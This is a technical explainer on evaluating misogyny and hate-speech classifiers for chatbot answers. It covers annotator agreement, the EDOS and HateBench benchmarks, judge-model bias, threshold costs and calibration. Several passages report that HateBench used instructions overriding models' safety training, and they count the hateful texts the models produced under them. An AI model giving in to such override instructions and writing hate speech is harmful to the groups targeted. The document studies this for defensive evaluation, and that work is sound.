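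The scheme has four overlapping categories of misogyny. Pejoratives are words that disparage women. Treatment covers threats and disrespectful actions, such as controlling a girlfriend. Derogation demeans women's intelligence, morals or bodies. Gendered personal attacks target an individual. Before discussing their labels, the annotators agreed only moderately on whether a comment was misogynistic (kappa 0.48). They agreed most on pejoratives (0.56) and least on gendered personal attacks (0.15), so the raw labels for those attacks would have been unreliable training data for a classifier.

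Kirk and colleagues built a larger collection, EDOS (Explainable Detection of Online Sexism), for a public competition. It contains 20,000 comments from Reddit and Gab, a social network popular with the far right. Three annotators decided whether each comment was sexist and, if so, assigned it to one of four categories and one of eleven narrower types. Experts resolved disagreements. In total, 24% of the comments were labelled sexist.

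All 19 annotators were women who had trained for the task and passed a screening test. Kirk and colleagues also tried untrained crowdworkers on 200 comments, with seven votes per comment. The crowdworkers' majority vote was right for 96% of the sexist comments but only 4% of the others, because it labelled nearly everything sexist. The trained women's majority vote was right for 96% of all the comments. The comparison is biased in favour of the trained group, because it apparently included only people who had already done well on the same test. Even so, a classifier trained on the crowdworkers' labels would have blocked almost everything.

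### Scores in 2023 and now

The EDOS competition used macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for each label. A system that never flags anything scores 0.43 on the yes-or-no task, because it does well on the non-sexist comments. Guest and colleagues' best classifier also had an F1 of 0.43, but they calculated it for misogynistic comments alone. The classifier flagged 138 comments, of which 52 were misogynistic, and missed another 51 misogynistic ones. It therefore works, though weakly, while the system that flags nothing is useless despite having the same score.

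| System | Sexist or not | Four categories | Eleven types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the commonest label | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Best competition entry for each task, 2023 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.2 with a simple prompt | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Extra examples of rare types, 2025 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Trained model plus simulated debate, 2025 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The extra examples come from *Explaining Matters* (2025), which describes adding training data for the five rarest types of sexism. The simulated debate and the GPT-5.2 result come from Alajmi and Pergola (2025), in *When in Doubt, Consult*. They trained a small Llama model and used its labels where its confidence was high. For the other comments, a larger model wrote opinions in the roles of a linguist, a psychologist, a lawyer, a gender-studies scholar, a victim of sexism and an ordinary person, then wrote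 replies to them, and another model made the decision. Each doubtful comment takes many calls to large models, so this would be slow for a chatbot whose user is waiting.

These are Alajmi and Pergola's results for each type, using the version with the best overall scores:

| Category | Type | Test comments | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats and incitement | Threats of harm | 16 | 0.25 |
| | Encouraging harm | 73 | 0.77 |
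| Derogation | Negative descriptions | 205 | 0.65 |
| | Aggressive or emotional attacks | 192 | 0.56 |
| | Dehumanising or sexually objectifying women | 57 | 0.53 |
| Animosity | Casual use of gendered slurs | 182 | 0.73 |
| | Stereotypes and "natural" differences | 119 | 0.72 |
| | Backhanded compliments | 18 | 0.97 |
| | Condescending explanations or advice | 14 | 0.93 |
| Prejudiced discussion | Supporting mistreatment of individual women | 21 | 0.19 |
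| | Supporting discrimination against women as a group | 73 | 0.20 |

The score of 0.97 for backhanded compliments does not show that the system can reliably detect polite sexism. This part of the test included only comments that people had already judged to be sexist, so the system only had to identify the type of sexism. That is much easier than finding a backhanded compliment among thousands of ordinary answers. The score is also based on only 18 examples.

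The system scored 0.25 for threats as a separate type, but 0.86 for threats and incitement together when it had to choose among the four broad categories. Most of its errors were probably between threatening a woman and encouraging someone else to harm her, which matters less for a screen that would block both. It scored 0.85 for prejudiced discussion as a single category. A company that only needs to decide whether to show an answer can ignore the eleven types, although they help it find what its classifier misses.

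GPT-5.2 was tested with a simple prompt and has since been replaced by newer models, so its weak results don't show that general-purpose models are bad at this task. *RA-DPO* (Wang, Raeissi and colleagues, 2026) compared five prompts across eight OpenAI models on EXIST, a collection of 6,920 English and Spanish posts. A one-line instruction gave an average F1 of 0.66, and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it only to 0.68. Definitions of five kinds of sexism, or a checklist of five criteria, raised it to 0.73. Written definitions seem to have helped more here than with reclaimed slurs.

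Training on labelled examples helped more than a better prompt, but it also led to more acceptable posts being flagged. With the checklist, GPT-4o caught 55% of the sexist posts and wrongly flagged 11% of the others. After training, it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 16%. Most of the improvement was on easy posts. On posts where at least two of the six annotators disagreed with the rest, accuracy rose only from 61% to between 63% and 67%, depending on the training method.

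Those difficult posts are common enough to matter, since the three annotators in EDOS disagreed over 22% of comments. A company can send such cases to people if the classifier gives them low confidence scores. One of Wang and colleagues' trained models classified about 82% of all posts correctly, and about 95% of the half it was most confident about. People would then have to judge the other half, which is impractical for live chatbot answers.

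### Words for women

Words for women can become a shortcut for classifiers, as "all immigrants" did in OpenAI's training data. *Unintended Bias in Misogyny Detection* (Nozza, Volpetti and Fersini, 2019) gives the example of "You are a woman", a harmless sentence that a misogyny classifier may score as misogynous. The same problem probably explains many of the errors in the Reddit study. Of the 86 comments that the classifier wrongly flagged, 83 contained no personal attack or counterspeech, and all 83 referred to women in some way.

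To measure this bias, Nozza and colleagues trained a classifier on 4,000 tweets and tested it on 1,464 short template phrases. Each phrase combined a word for women with a positive or negative term, such as "amazing" or "filthy", and every word for women was paired with the same terms. The classifier scored a misogynous text higher than a harmless one 72% of the time for real tweets, but only 63% of the time for the templates. Guessing would achieve 50%.

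The researchers then added harmless tweets to the training data, choosing ones that contained the words that appeared most disproportionately in misogynous examples. The best version halved the variation in false-positive rates between words. But it raised the chance of ranking a pair of template phrases correctly by only one percentage point, and the classifier missed more of the misogynous phrases. A developer who tries this remedy should therefore measure recall as well as false positives.

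The choice of harmless examples also matters. One of Nozza and colleagues' templates says that women "should be protected" and is labelled "non-misogynous". That label is correct if misogyny means hatred, but in EDOS, a comment calling women delicate flowers "who need to be cherished" is an example of sexism. Training a classifier on many templates like that one would teach it to allow protective sexism.

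### Polite sexism, jokes and threats that look like questions

Kirk and colleagues examined the mistakes shared by all ten of the best competition systems. Out of 4,000 test comments, the systems all missed the same 100 sexist ones and all wrongly flagged the same 62 acceptable ones. The largest group of missed comments was animosity, which includes stereotypes and backhanded compliments. But animosity is also a large category, and dividing the misses by the size of each category gives a different ranking:

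| Category | Sexist comments in the test | Missed by all ten systems |
|---|---|---|
| Prejudiced discussion | 94 | About 17% |
| Animosity | 333 | About 12% |
| Threats and incitement | 89 | About 10% |
| Derogation | 454 | About 7% |

The table counts only the comments that all ten systems missed, so any single system would have missed more. The figure for threats is the most worrying, because the systems missed threats more often than ordinary derogation even though threats usually contain violent words. One of the missed comments was phrased as a technical question about how to learn to choke women.

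Some of the missed comments were compliments on the surface, such as one assuring readers that women can manage science too. Others were jokes, such as one in which a man says his new smart car won't start when his wife is in the driving seat. Nothing in the joke is rude, and a reader has to know the stereotype about women drivers to understand it. Irony and rarer insults such as "hag" were also difficult to detect.

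These errors matter more for chatbots than one would expect from the numbers. A chatbot trained to avoid abuse will rarely write "I hate women", but it may well produce a joke about wives or a reference letter that praises a woman only for being warm. Only 91 of the 20,000 comments in EDOS are backhanded compliments, so a company would need to collect more examples of its own.

### When women describe abuse

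Women who describe or condemn abuse often repeat the abuser's words, and classifiers may flag them for it. The comments that all ten systems wrongly flagged included an angry complaint that women have to entertain men to keep them from attacking. In the Reddit study, the classifier flagged a comment about a man who had responded to a murder by telling other men to stop killing women. The comment contained violent language and the word "women", but no hostility to women.

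Suppose Priya asks the office chatbot to help her write a complaint to the personnel department about a colleague who harassed her. A useful draft will record what he said about her dress and may have to quote an obscene message. If the classifier withholds the draft, it stops a victim from reporting harassment. Developers should include complaints, witness statements and advice to victims among the test examples that the classifier should allow, with the abuse quoted in full.

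Criticism of one woman is harder to judge. Kirk and colleagues list it among the common causes of false positives, but one of their examples also says that women can be dumb, and many readers would flag that comment too. The researchers rechecked 100 of the shared errors and found that 24 were labelling mistakes, though they considered nine of these to be grey areas. The best systems are therefore probably a little better than their scores suggest.

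### Abuse of Muslim, Black and lesbian women

Some abuse targets women both for being women and for something else. "Muslim women are too oppressed to think for themselves" is sexist and anti-Muslim, though it is phrased as sympathy. EDOS includes such combinations in its definition of sexism, but treats abuse aimed mainly at another group as non-sexist. Annotators noted another target in about one in seven of the comments labelled non-sexist. A classifier trained on EDOS therefore learns to pass racism and antisemitism, so a second classifier is needed to detect them.

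The narrower labels can also hide part of the abuse. Guest and colleagues give an example of a comment that insults a woman's looks by comparing Diane Abbott, a Black British politician, to a monkey. The comparison is an old racist insult, but the label records only an attack on a woman's appearance. A classifier trained on labels like this one would undercount racism against Black women.

Perspective seems to perform worse on text about lesbians when a language model wrote it. *HateBench* reports an F1 of 0.84 for human-written text and 0.68 for text written by language models. A company that scores sexism, racism and religious hatred separately can test the same sentences about women, Muslims and Muslim women to see whether combining the two identities lowers any of the scores.

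### What language models write about women

The collections described so far consist of posts by people. *HateBench* also offers some evidence about models, because it counts what six of them, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote about 34 groups. Half of the prompts asked for something positive or neutral about a group and half for something toxic, harmful or negative. In two-thirds of the attempts, the researchers added instructions designed to override the model's safety training. Annotators then labelled each answer as hateful, acceptable or a refusal:

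| Group | Attempts | Refusals | Acceptable | Hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 324 | 100 | 119 | 105 |
| Men | 324 | 85 | 92 | 147 |

The models produced hateful text about men more often than about women. Developers may have trained them more carefully to avoid misogyny, though the test can't confirm that. These figures also don't show how often a chatbot insults women in ordinary use, because most of the attempts were meant to provoke hateful text. The models are also several generations old.

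A GPT-4 answer praising women's ability to multitask, in a text full of swear words, shows how hard the labels are to apply. The annotators labelled it acceptable, while OpenAI's moderation service flagged it as hate. *HateBench* treats this as a false positive caused by the swearing. But the idea that women are naturally good at multitasking is a stereotype, and an annotator following the EDOS guideline might have called the text sexist, so it may have been questionable even if the swearing triggered the flag.

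The prompts in *HateBench* are about women in general, so the results don't show how a model treats a particular woman. A company could test that by asking its chatbot for jokes about a woman named Priya, references for her and summaries of complaints about her, then repeating the requests with a man's name. Annotators should label hostility, stereotypes, sexual remarks and threats separately. Some stereotypes will show only when the two sets are compared, for instance if the chatbot calls Priya "supportive" in her references and the man "decisive" in his.

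## Testing the classifier on text written by models

Most of the classifiers and test collections described so far rely on social media posts written by people. A chatbot's answers differ from those posts, so good results on posts don't guarantee good results on answers. In tests on model-written text, classifiers trained on posts recognised blatant hatred quite well, but some also flagged a lot of acceptable text, especially when it contained swearing.

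### How answers differ from posts

A hateful post is often a single sentence, while a chatbot may write several paragraphs with one demeaning line in the middle. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) tested whether three small language models could find hateful, offensive or toxic sentences mixed with harmless ones. The models missed more harmful sentences as the text grew from 600 to 6,000 tokens, and generally did best on those near the beginning. The sentences came from unrelated posts, so a coherent answer might be easier or harder to check.

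Scoring each sentence separately makes a classifier more likely to flag an acceptable answer. If it wrongly flags 1% of acceptable sentences and its errors are independent, it will flag about 18% of acceptable 20-sentence answers. Splitting an answer can also separate a hateful quotation from the sentence that condemns it.

Models write fluently, so they can make hostility sound reasonable. Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) generated 4,745 texts for *SoftHateBench* that keep a hostile position but argue for it without open abuse. Encoders, general-purpose language models and safety models all did worse on these texts than on overt hatred.

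Disclaimers can cause the opposite error. One answer in *HateBench* begins by saying that some people have negative beliefs about Muslims, then explains that Muslims are diverse and deserve respect. A classifier that responds mainly to the opening words would flag an answer that rejects prejudice.

Chatbots also address their users as "you", which some language models misclassify as hostile. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, had Claude Haiku 5.5 label news comments that people had judged non-toxic. Haiku flagged 12% of the comments without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more, while a single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. But Haiku did not over-flag "you" in conversations between people and chatbots, so a weakness found on posts may not affect chatbot answers.

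The subject of a response may also affect how the classifier scores it. In *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026) rewrote toxic prompts to fit finance, social media, chemical engineering and sport, then had five older models respond. Perspective flagged fewer responses in all four fields. They conclude that specialised vocabulary makes toxicity harder for the classifier to detect, but the models may have written milder responses to the rewritten prompts, and only human labels on the responses could show whether they did.

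### What HateBench found

*HateBench*, which supplied the earlier counts of hateful text about women and men, also tests classifiers on text written by models. Six models produced 11,016 texts from short prompts about 34 groups. Two-thirds of the texts were generated with one of two sets of instructions to override the model's safety training. Two researchers labelled each text, and a third joined them when they disagreed. Excluding refusals, the collection has 7,838 texts, 3,641 hateful and 4,197 acceptable. Agreement between labellers was high overall (Krippendorff's alpha 0.85) but lower for texts by OPT, an older Meta model (0.61).

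The researchers tested eight detectors on these texts and on a set of human posts. The F1 scores below are averages of the scores for hateful and acceptable text:

| Detector | All six models | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Human posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.864 | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.742 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.852 | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.632 |
| LFTW | 0.825 | 0.844 | 0.710 | 0.660 |
| Perspective | 0.821 | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.679 |
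| HSBERT | 0.785 | 0.813 | 0.606 | 0.548 |
| Detoxify (original) | 0.782 | 0.782 | 0.598 | 0.595 |
| BERT-HateXplain | 0.755 | 0.773 | 0.613 | 0.558 |
| Detoxify (unbiased) | 0.730 | 0.700 | 0.584 | 0.543 |

Every detector did better on the model-written texts as a whole than on human posts. This offers limited reassurance, because the prompts were blunt and 91% of the hateful texts came from attempts with override instructions. A model asked for something toxic about immigrants will usually produce crude abuse, which is easier to recognise than an unprompted stereotype in a reference letter.

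Most detectors did much worse on GPT-4's texts than on GPT-3.5's. Perspective correctly passed 81.5% of GPT-3.5's acceptable texts but only 46.3% of GPT-4's, wrongly flagging about 390 of GPT-4's 726. Combined with the F1 scores, these figures imply that it caught about 94% of GPT-3.5's hateful texts and 98% of GPT-4's. Perspective's results therefore don't fit the suggestion in *HateBench* that detectors have trouble identifying hate speech from more capable models.

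Swearing probably explains many of those false positives. Profanity appeared in 53% of GPT-4's acceptable texts and 17% of GPT-3.5's. Both sets of override instructions told the model to swear constantly. GPT-4 seems to have often followed that instruction while still producing harmless text about the group, whereas GPT-3.5 produced more than three times as many hateful texts as GPT-4.

Perspective's score of 0.621 is therefore a poor predictor of how it would perform on text from an office chatbot, which rarely swears, but is more relevant to a tool for comic novelists. TweetHate's score barely fell between the two models, so swearing does not always make a classifier trained on posts much worse.

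Perspective's F1 on model-written text also varied by group, from 0.667 for texts about gay people to 0.933 for texts about Christians. On human posts about gay people it was 0.804. To find out which words mattered most, the researchers replaced one word at a time and measured how the score changed. For Perspective, OpenAI's service and TweetHate, the most influential word was "gay", which suggests the same kind of shortcut that OpenAI found with "all immigrants" in its training data.

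### The 2026 replication

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated the study with the six original models and three newer ones. They used the same prompts and override instructions, which gave 1,836 attempts per model and 16,524 in total. They could not label so many texts by hand, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

| Model | Hateful texts, original study | Hateful texts, replication | Refusals, replication |
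|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,079 | 455 | 1,043 |
| GPT-4 | 321 | 0 | 1,137 |
| Vicuna | 703 | 874 | 201 |
| Baichuan2 | 677 | 873 | 111 |
| Dolly2 | 551 | 857 | 8 |
| OPT | 310 | 742 | 24 |
| GPT-5-nano | Not tested | 0 | 1,521 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Not tested | 0 | 1,520 |
| Mistral-7B | Not tested | 1,253 | 6 |

GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss-20b produced no text that the judge labelled hateful. OpenAI may have trained its models to resist the override instructions, which came from the original study, so other prompts could still produce hateful text. Mistral-7B, a small model that anyone can download, refused only six times and wrote 1,253 hateful texts. A company that runs a model like this needs an output classifier much more.

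The rise for the four older downloadable models is harder to interpret, because they are the same versions the original study used. Some of the rise may come from replacing human annotators with GPT-5-mini, which tended to label acceptable texts as hateful.

Religion had the highest share of hateful texts of any identity category, as *HateBench* also found. Excluding refusals, about 52% of the texts about religious groups were hateful, compared with about 43% for both sexual orientation and disability. The share was 53% for Muslims, 55% for Christians and 41% for women. As in the original study, these figures don't show what models write in ordinary use.

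Both studies also found that deliberately altered text lowers detection.

### How much the threshold matters

*HateBench* does not state the thresholds at which its detectors flagged a text. Becker and colleagues contacted the original researchers and worked the values out from the published scores. For one experiment, the original researchers selected texts that scored at least 0.356 on Perspective and 0.055 on OpenAI's older moderation model. Repeating their work with the usual threshold of 0.5 would give quite different results.

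Becker and colleagues then calculated F1 at every threshold. For TweetHate, LFTW and both versions of Detoxify, the curve was flat over a wide range, so a poorly chosen threshold would lower F1 only slightly. For Perspective and OpenAI's newer moderation model, F1 peaked and fell on either side, because more texts had middling scores. HSBERT and BERT-HateXplain worked well only within a narrow range of low thresholds. A company whose classifier is more sensitive to the threshold should be especially careful to choose it using its own data.

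The replication chose the threshold with the highest F1 for each detector, using the same texts on which it reported the results. This makes the detectors look slightly better than they would on new text. A company should choose the threshold on one set of labelled answers and measure errors on another.

A threshold that works well on average can fail for one group. On text about gay people, Becker and colleagues report that Perspective flagged 87 hateful samples and 508 acceptable ones, a precision of 15%. One false positive was a statement that gay people are awesome and that the writer was glad to be gay. The problem did not appear in the original study's results, so the researchers attribute it to their own thresholds.

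The counts add up to 595 texts, which is puzzling because *HateBench* has only 222 texts about gay people and the replication's new collection has 314. The example is still good evidence that this kind of error happens, but the counts can't be used to estimate how often.

### When a model writes almost no hate

F1 is of little use for testing a classifier on a model that writes no hateful text. Recall is undefined because there are no hateful answers to find. If the classifier flags anything, its precision and F1 are both zero, whether it wrongly flagged one answer or a thousand. Becker and colleagues conclude that detectors still perform worse on newer models such as GPT-5, but GPT-5-nano wrote nothing hateful, so F1 cannot support that claim.

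F1 can also mislead when hate is merely rare. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of hateful answers and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable ones:

| | Balanced test | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful answers | 1,000 | 10 |
| Acceptable answers | 1,000 | 9,990 |
| Hateful answers caught | 900 | 9 |
| Acceptable answers flagged | 10 | 100 |
| Precision | 99% | 8% |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.15 |

The classifier makes errors at the same rates in both columns, but F1 falls from 0.94 to 0.15 because so few answers are hateful. For a chatbot that rarely writes hate, the false-positive rate on real answers and the number of wrong flags per 10,000 answers are more useful measures than F1.

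The company then has to measure recall separately, on hateful text from another source. Such text is easy to get from a model like Mistral-7B, but it may be cruder than the hateful text a safer chatbot occasionally produces, so the measured recall is probably an overestimate.

### Language models as judges

Using a language model to label test data is cheap and fast, but the labels need checking. GPT-5-mini's labels differed from human labels on 13.6% of the original *HateBench* texts. It labelled 18% of the acceptable texts as hateful and missed 8% of the hateful ones. In a sample of 900 new texts, the overall disagreement rate was 12.4%. The error rate also depended on which model wrote the text. In the new sample, GPT-5-mini's labels differed from human labels on 36% of OPT's texts and on none of those by GPT-5-nano or gpt-oss-20b.

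A company can correct for these errors if people have labelled some of the same texts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard formula. Applied to hateful text, it is:

true share = (judged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Suppose a judge labels 25% of a chatbot's answers hateful and has the same error rates as GPT-5-mini on *HateBench*, with a false-positive rate of 0.178 and a recall of 0.918. The corrected share is (0.25 − 0.178) / (0.918 − 0.178), or about 10%. The uncorrected figure is about two and a half times that.

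The correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the chatbot's answers as on the texts that people checked. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of checked texts for several models without justification. GPT-5-mini's very different results for OPT and GPT-5-nano illustrate the danger.

A judge model may also inflate the score of a classifier from the same company. On the human-labelled *HateBench* texts, TweetHate had a slightly higher F1 than OpenAI's newer moderation model, 0.844 to 0.838. On the new texts, which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini labelled, OpenAI's moderation model scored higher, 0.891 to 0.824. Becker and colleagues suggest that the moderation model did well because it and the judge share a developer. The two sets of texts also differed, so the shared developer may explain only part of the change.

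Even very accurate judges can treat groups differently. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four recent language models on sentences that were identical except for the group they named. All four scored above 95% on balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on hateful text and its accuracy on acceptable text. But one model missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and another missed them 4.4 points more often.

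Judging by its explanations, the first model usually missed hateful sentences about women because it classified them as personal dislike or attacks on one individual, though it had recognised the same sentences about another group as hatred. Adding a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not eliminate this difference. A company that used such a model to compare misogyny with religious hatred would underestimate misogyny.

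Changing the judge can also change the measured amount of hate. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) compared language models with people on a ten-question scale of hatefulness. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, ranked comments in nearly the same order as people did, but they had a much higher threshold for calling a comment dehumanising or violent. Across 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be less likely to label comments hateful (correlation 0.52). If the hate rate falls after a company upgrades its judge, the drop may therefore come entirely from the new judge.

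These problems make a judge better suited to sorting large numbers of answers than to replacing human labels. Another reason to keep people involved is that their disagreements are informative. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) points out that language models used as annotators tend to agree with each other more than people do, so disagreement over contested texts can disappear from the data.

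### Building a local test set

A company can learn more from a small test on its own chatbot's answers than from a published score. It should start with a random sample of real answers, taken before the classifier withholds any. The sample should include short and long answers and cover every task the chatbot performs, such as summarising emails and drafting complaints. The company should keep the user's request with each answer.

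A random sample gives a good estimate of the false-positive rate but will contain very little hate, like OpenAI's random samples of its traffic. Even if annotators find no hate in 1,000 answers, the true rate of hate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%.

Labelling only the flagged answers would not reveal what the classifier misses. Suppose it flags 500 of 100,000 answers and people find that 250 of the flags are correct. They then label 1,000 of the passed answers at random and find two that violate the rule. At that rate, the 99,500 passed answers contain about 199 missed violations, so recall is only about 56%. Because this estimate is based on just two missed violations, the true recall could be anywhere from about 26% to 91%. To narrow that range, the company would need to label many more passed answers, or sample higher-scoring ones more often and weight the results to correct for this.

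The next step is to add boundary cases, which are rare in a random sample but likely to cause mistakes:

- praise, history and neutral information about each group, with words such as "gay" and "Muslim"
- swearing that attacks nobody
- refusals, news summaries and complaints that quote abuse
- polite arguments for excluding a group, and stereotypes phrased as compliments
- long answers with a single hateful sentence near the end
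- sentences that differ only in the group they name

The company should report results for these cases separately from those for the random sample. If it combined them, the error rate would depend mostly on how many difficult examples it added.

People should then label the answers using the company's written rule, without seeing the classifier's scores. At least two people should read each answer, and a third should help with disagreements, as in *HateBench*. The company should keep each person's vote because, as *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) notes, low agreement on hate speech is common even when annotators have detailed guidelines.

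The results should show each attribute and group separately, with the number of examples and a confidence interval. Suppose the classifier catches 45 of 50 hateful answers about Muslims. The observed recall is 90%, but another 50 answers would probably give a somewhat different figure. A simple method, a version of which Lee and colleagues use, adds two successes and two failures before calculating a 95% interval:

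- adjusted share = (45 + 2) / (50 + 4) = 0.870
- margin = 1.96 × √(0.870 × 0.130 / 54) = 0.090
- interval = 0.870 ± 0.090, or about 78% to 96%

The same calculation gives these intervals for some other invented results:

| Hateful answers about | Caught | Observed recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 45 of 50 | 90% | 78% to 96% |
| Christians | 40 of 50 | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| All groups | 450 of 500 | 90% | 87% to 92% |

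The gap between Muslims and Christians could easily be due to chance. The company could check whether the classifier treats them differently by labeling more answers about both groups, or by testing the same sentences with only the group's name changed. The intervals cover only the uncertainty from a limited sample. They do not account for annotators' mistakes, or for test examples that are easier than the chatbot's real answers.

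## Setting the threshold

With a labelled test set, a company can count the mistakes its classifier would make at each possible threshold. A lower threshold catches more of the offensive answers but also withholds more of the acceptable ones, so the company has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. Many programs use a default of 0.5, which makes sense only if the scores are accurate probabilities and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide from the widely used software library scikit-learn, says this default is probably not the best choice.

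### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that an answer violates the rule, c_FP the harm from a false positive (a wrongful block), and c_FN the harm from a false negative (a miss).

Blocking the answer is a mistake only if it is acceptable, so blocking costs (1 − p) × c_FP on average. Showing it is a mistake only if it violates the rule, so showing it costs p × c_FN. Blocking is cheaper when:

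p × c_FN > (1 − p) × c_FP

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.048. The office chatbot should then withhold a joke about Yusuf that has a 5% chance of being demeaning. Similarly, a bank may refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate, an example Elkan (2001) gives in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*.

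Elkan also warns against measuring different costs from different baselines. Withholding a demeaning joke is the right decision, but it still has a cost, because the user gets an apology instead of a joke. The cost of a miss should therefore be how much more it costs to show a violating answer than to withhold it. The cost of a wrongful block is how much more it costs to withhold an acceptable answer than to show it.

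To set the threshold, a company only needs to judge how many times as bad it is to show a demeaning answer as to withhold an acceptable one. It doesn't need to put a monetary value on either mistake. It can estimate the ratio by asking staff how many acceptable answers they would withhold to stop one demeaning answer. If they say 20, they consider showing the demeaning answer 20 times as bad. People will probably disagree about the number, but it is better to argue about it openly than to accept a default setting.

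Some evaluations focus on one kind of mistake instead of weighing both. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, which compares 14 guard models, treats recall as the critical measure on the grounds that missing harmful content is the greater risk. That may be true, but recall alone can't set the threshold, because a classifier that blocks everything has perfect recall.

### A million answers a day

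Suppose a chatbot writes a million answers a day and 0.1% of them violate the rule. That makes 1,000 violating answers and 999,000 acceptable ones. The company can run its classifier at a low threshold (setting A) or a high one (setting B):

| | Setting A | Setting B | No classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 70% | 0% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Violating answers blocked | 900 | 700 | 0 |
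| Violating answers shown | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Acceptable answers blocked | 9,990 | 999 | 0 |
| Precision | 8% | 41% | None |
| Total cost if a miss costs 20 wrongful blocks | 11,990 | 6,999 | 20,000 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 100 wrongful blocks | 19,990 | 30,999 | 100,000 |

Setting A stops 200 more violating answers than setting B but wrongly blocks 8,991 more acceptable ones, or about 45 for each extra violating answer it stops. A is therefore better than B only if missing a violating answer is more than about 45 times as bad as blocking an acceptable one. By the same reasoning, B is better than no classifier if a miss is more than about 1.4 times as bad as a wrongful block.

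These break-even points depend on the base rate. If 1% of the answers violated the rule, setting A would stop 2,000 more violating answers than B and wrongly block 8,910 more acceptable ones. Setting A would then be worth using if a miss were only 4.5 times as bad as a wrongful block. A company may therefore need different thresholds for products with different base rates, even if it considers a miss equally serious in all of them.

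Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, uses the same reasoning to compare language models that act as classifiers. The formula for the average cost per text is:

cost = (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate + base rate × cost ratio × miss rate

Here the cost ratio is how many times worse it is to miss a harmful text than to block an acceptable one. Hu tested six older, freely downloadable models on about 1,400 texts, half of them harmful. With errors weighted this way, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B was the best choice under most assumptions. When at most 5% of texts were harmful, OLMo-2-7B was better because it wrongly flagged only 10% of the acceptable texts, although it missed 54% of the harmful ones.

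The comparison leaves out the option of using no classifier. If one text in a thousand is harmful, using OLMo is better than using no classifier only when a miss is more than 200 times as bad as a wrongful block. That ratio is probably too high for ordinary chatbot answers, because the test included acceptable texts chosen to look suspicious. Still, a company should include "no classifier" in its calculation, especially if its chatbot rarely writes anything harmful.

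### What a score of 0.9 means when violations are rare

The cost rule requires a probability, and a classifier's score may not be one. Even a well-calibrated score is correct only when the share of harmful texts is similar to that in the calibration data.

Suppose a classifier is calibrated on a test set in which half the texts violate the rule. Of the texts that score 0.9, nine violate it for every one that doesn't. In ordinary use, there might be 999 acceptable texts for every violating one. If everything else stays the same, the texts that score 0.9 will then include nine violating ones for every 999 acceptable ones, so the probability that such a text violates the rule is 9 / 1,008, or about 0.9%.

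Elkan proves the general version of this correction. It is easiest to write with odds, which are a probability divided by one minus that probability:

new odds = old odds × (odds of a violation in use / odds of a violation in the test set)

This table gives the corrected probabilities for a classifier that is calibrated on a half-violating test set:

| Score | If 1% of answers violate the rule | If 0.1% violate it |
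|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% |

With a cost ratio of 20, the company should block answers whose true probability of violating the rule is above 0.048. After the correction, at a base rate of 0.1%, that corresponds to a score of about 0.98 on this classifier. A developer who entered 0.048 as the score threshold would block answers with as little as a 1 in 20,000 chance of violating the rule.

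This mistake is easy to make because many test sets are balanced and some vendors adjust their scores to a balanced sample, as Perspective did. If a vendor's documentation doesn't mention the base rate, the developer can't apply the formula and will need local data.

The formula also assumes that only the base rate changes. But a test set's acceptable texts are often harder to classify than a chatbot's normal answers, which are mostly about routine topics such as spreadsheets and meeting times. Few of those answers will score 0.9, so the formula probably understates the chance that an answer with that score is a violation. On the other hand, the chatbot's violating answers may be subtler than those in the test set and get lower scores. The correction is a good first estimate, but a company should check it against its own chatbot's answers.

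### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which compares a classifier's confidence with how often it is right. Confidence here means the probability the classifier gives to its own decision, so a score of 0.1 counts as 90% confidence that the text is acceptable.

To calculate ECE, researchers sort the decisions into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, write it as:

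ECE = Σ (texts in the group / all texts) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a classifier makes 600 decisions with an average confidence of 98% and gets 95% of them right. It makes another 400 with an average confidence of 80% and gets 60% right. The gaps are 3 and 20 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 20, or 9.8%. A perfectly calibrated classifier would have an ECE of 0.

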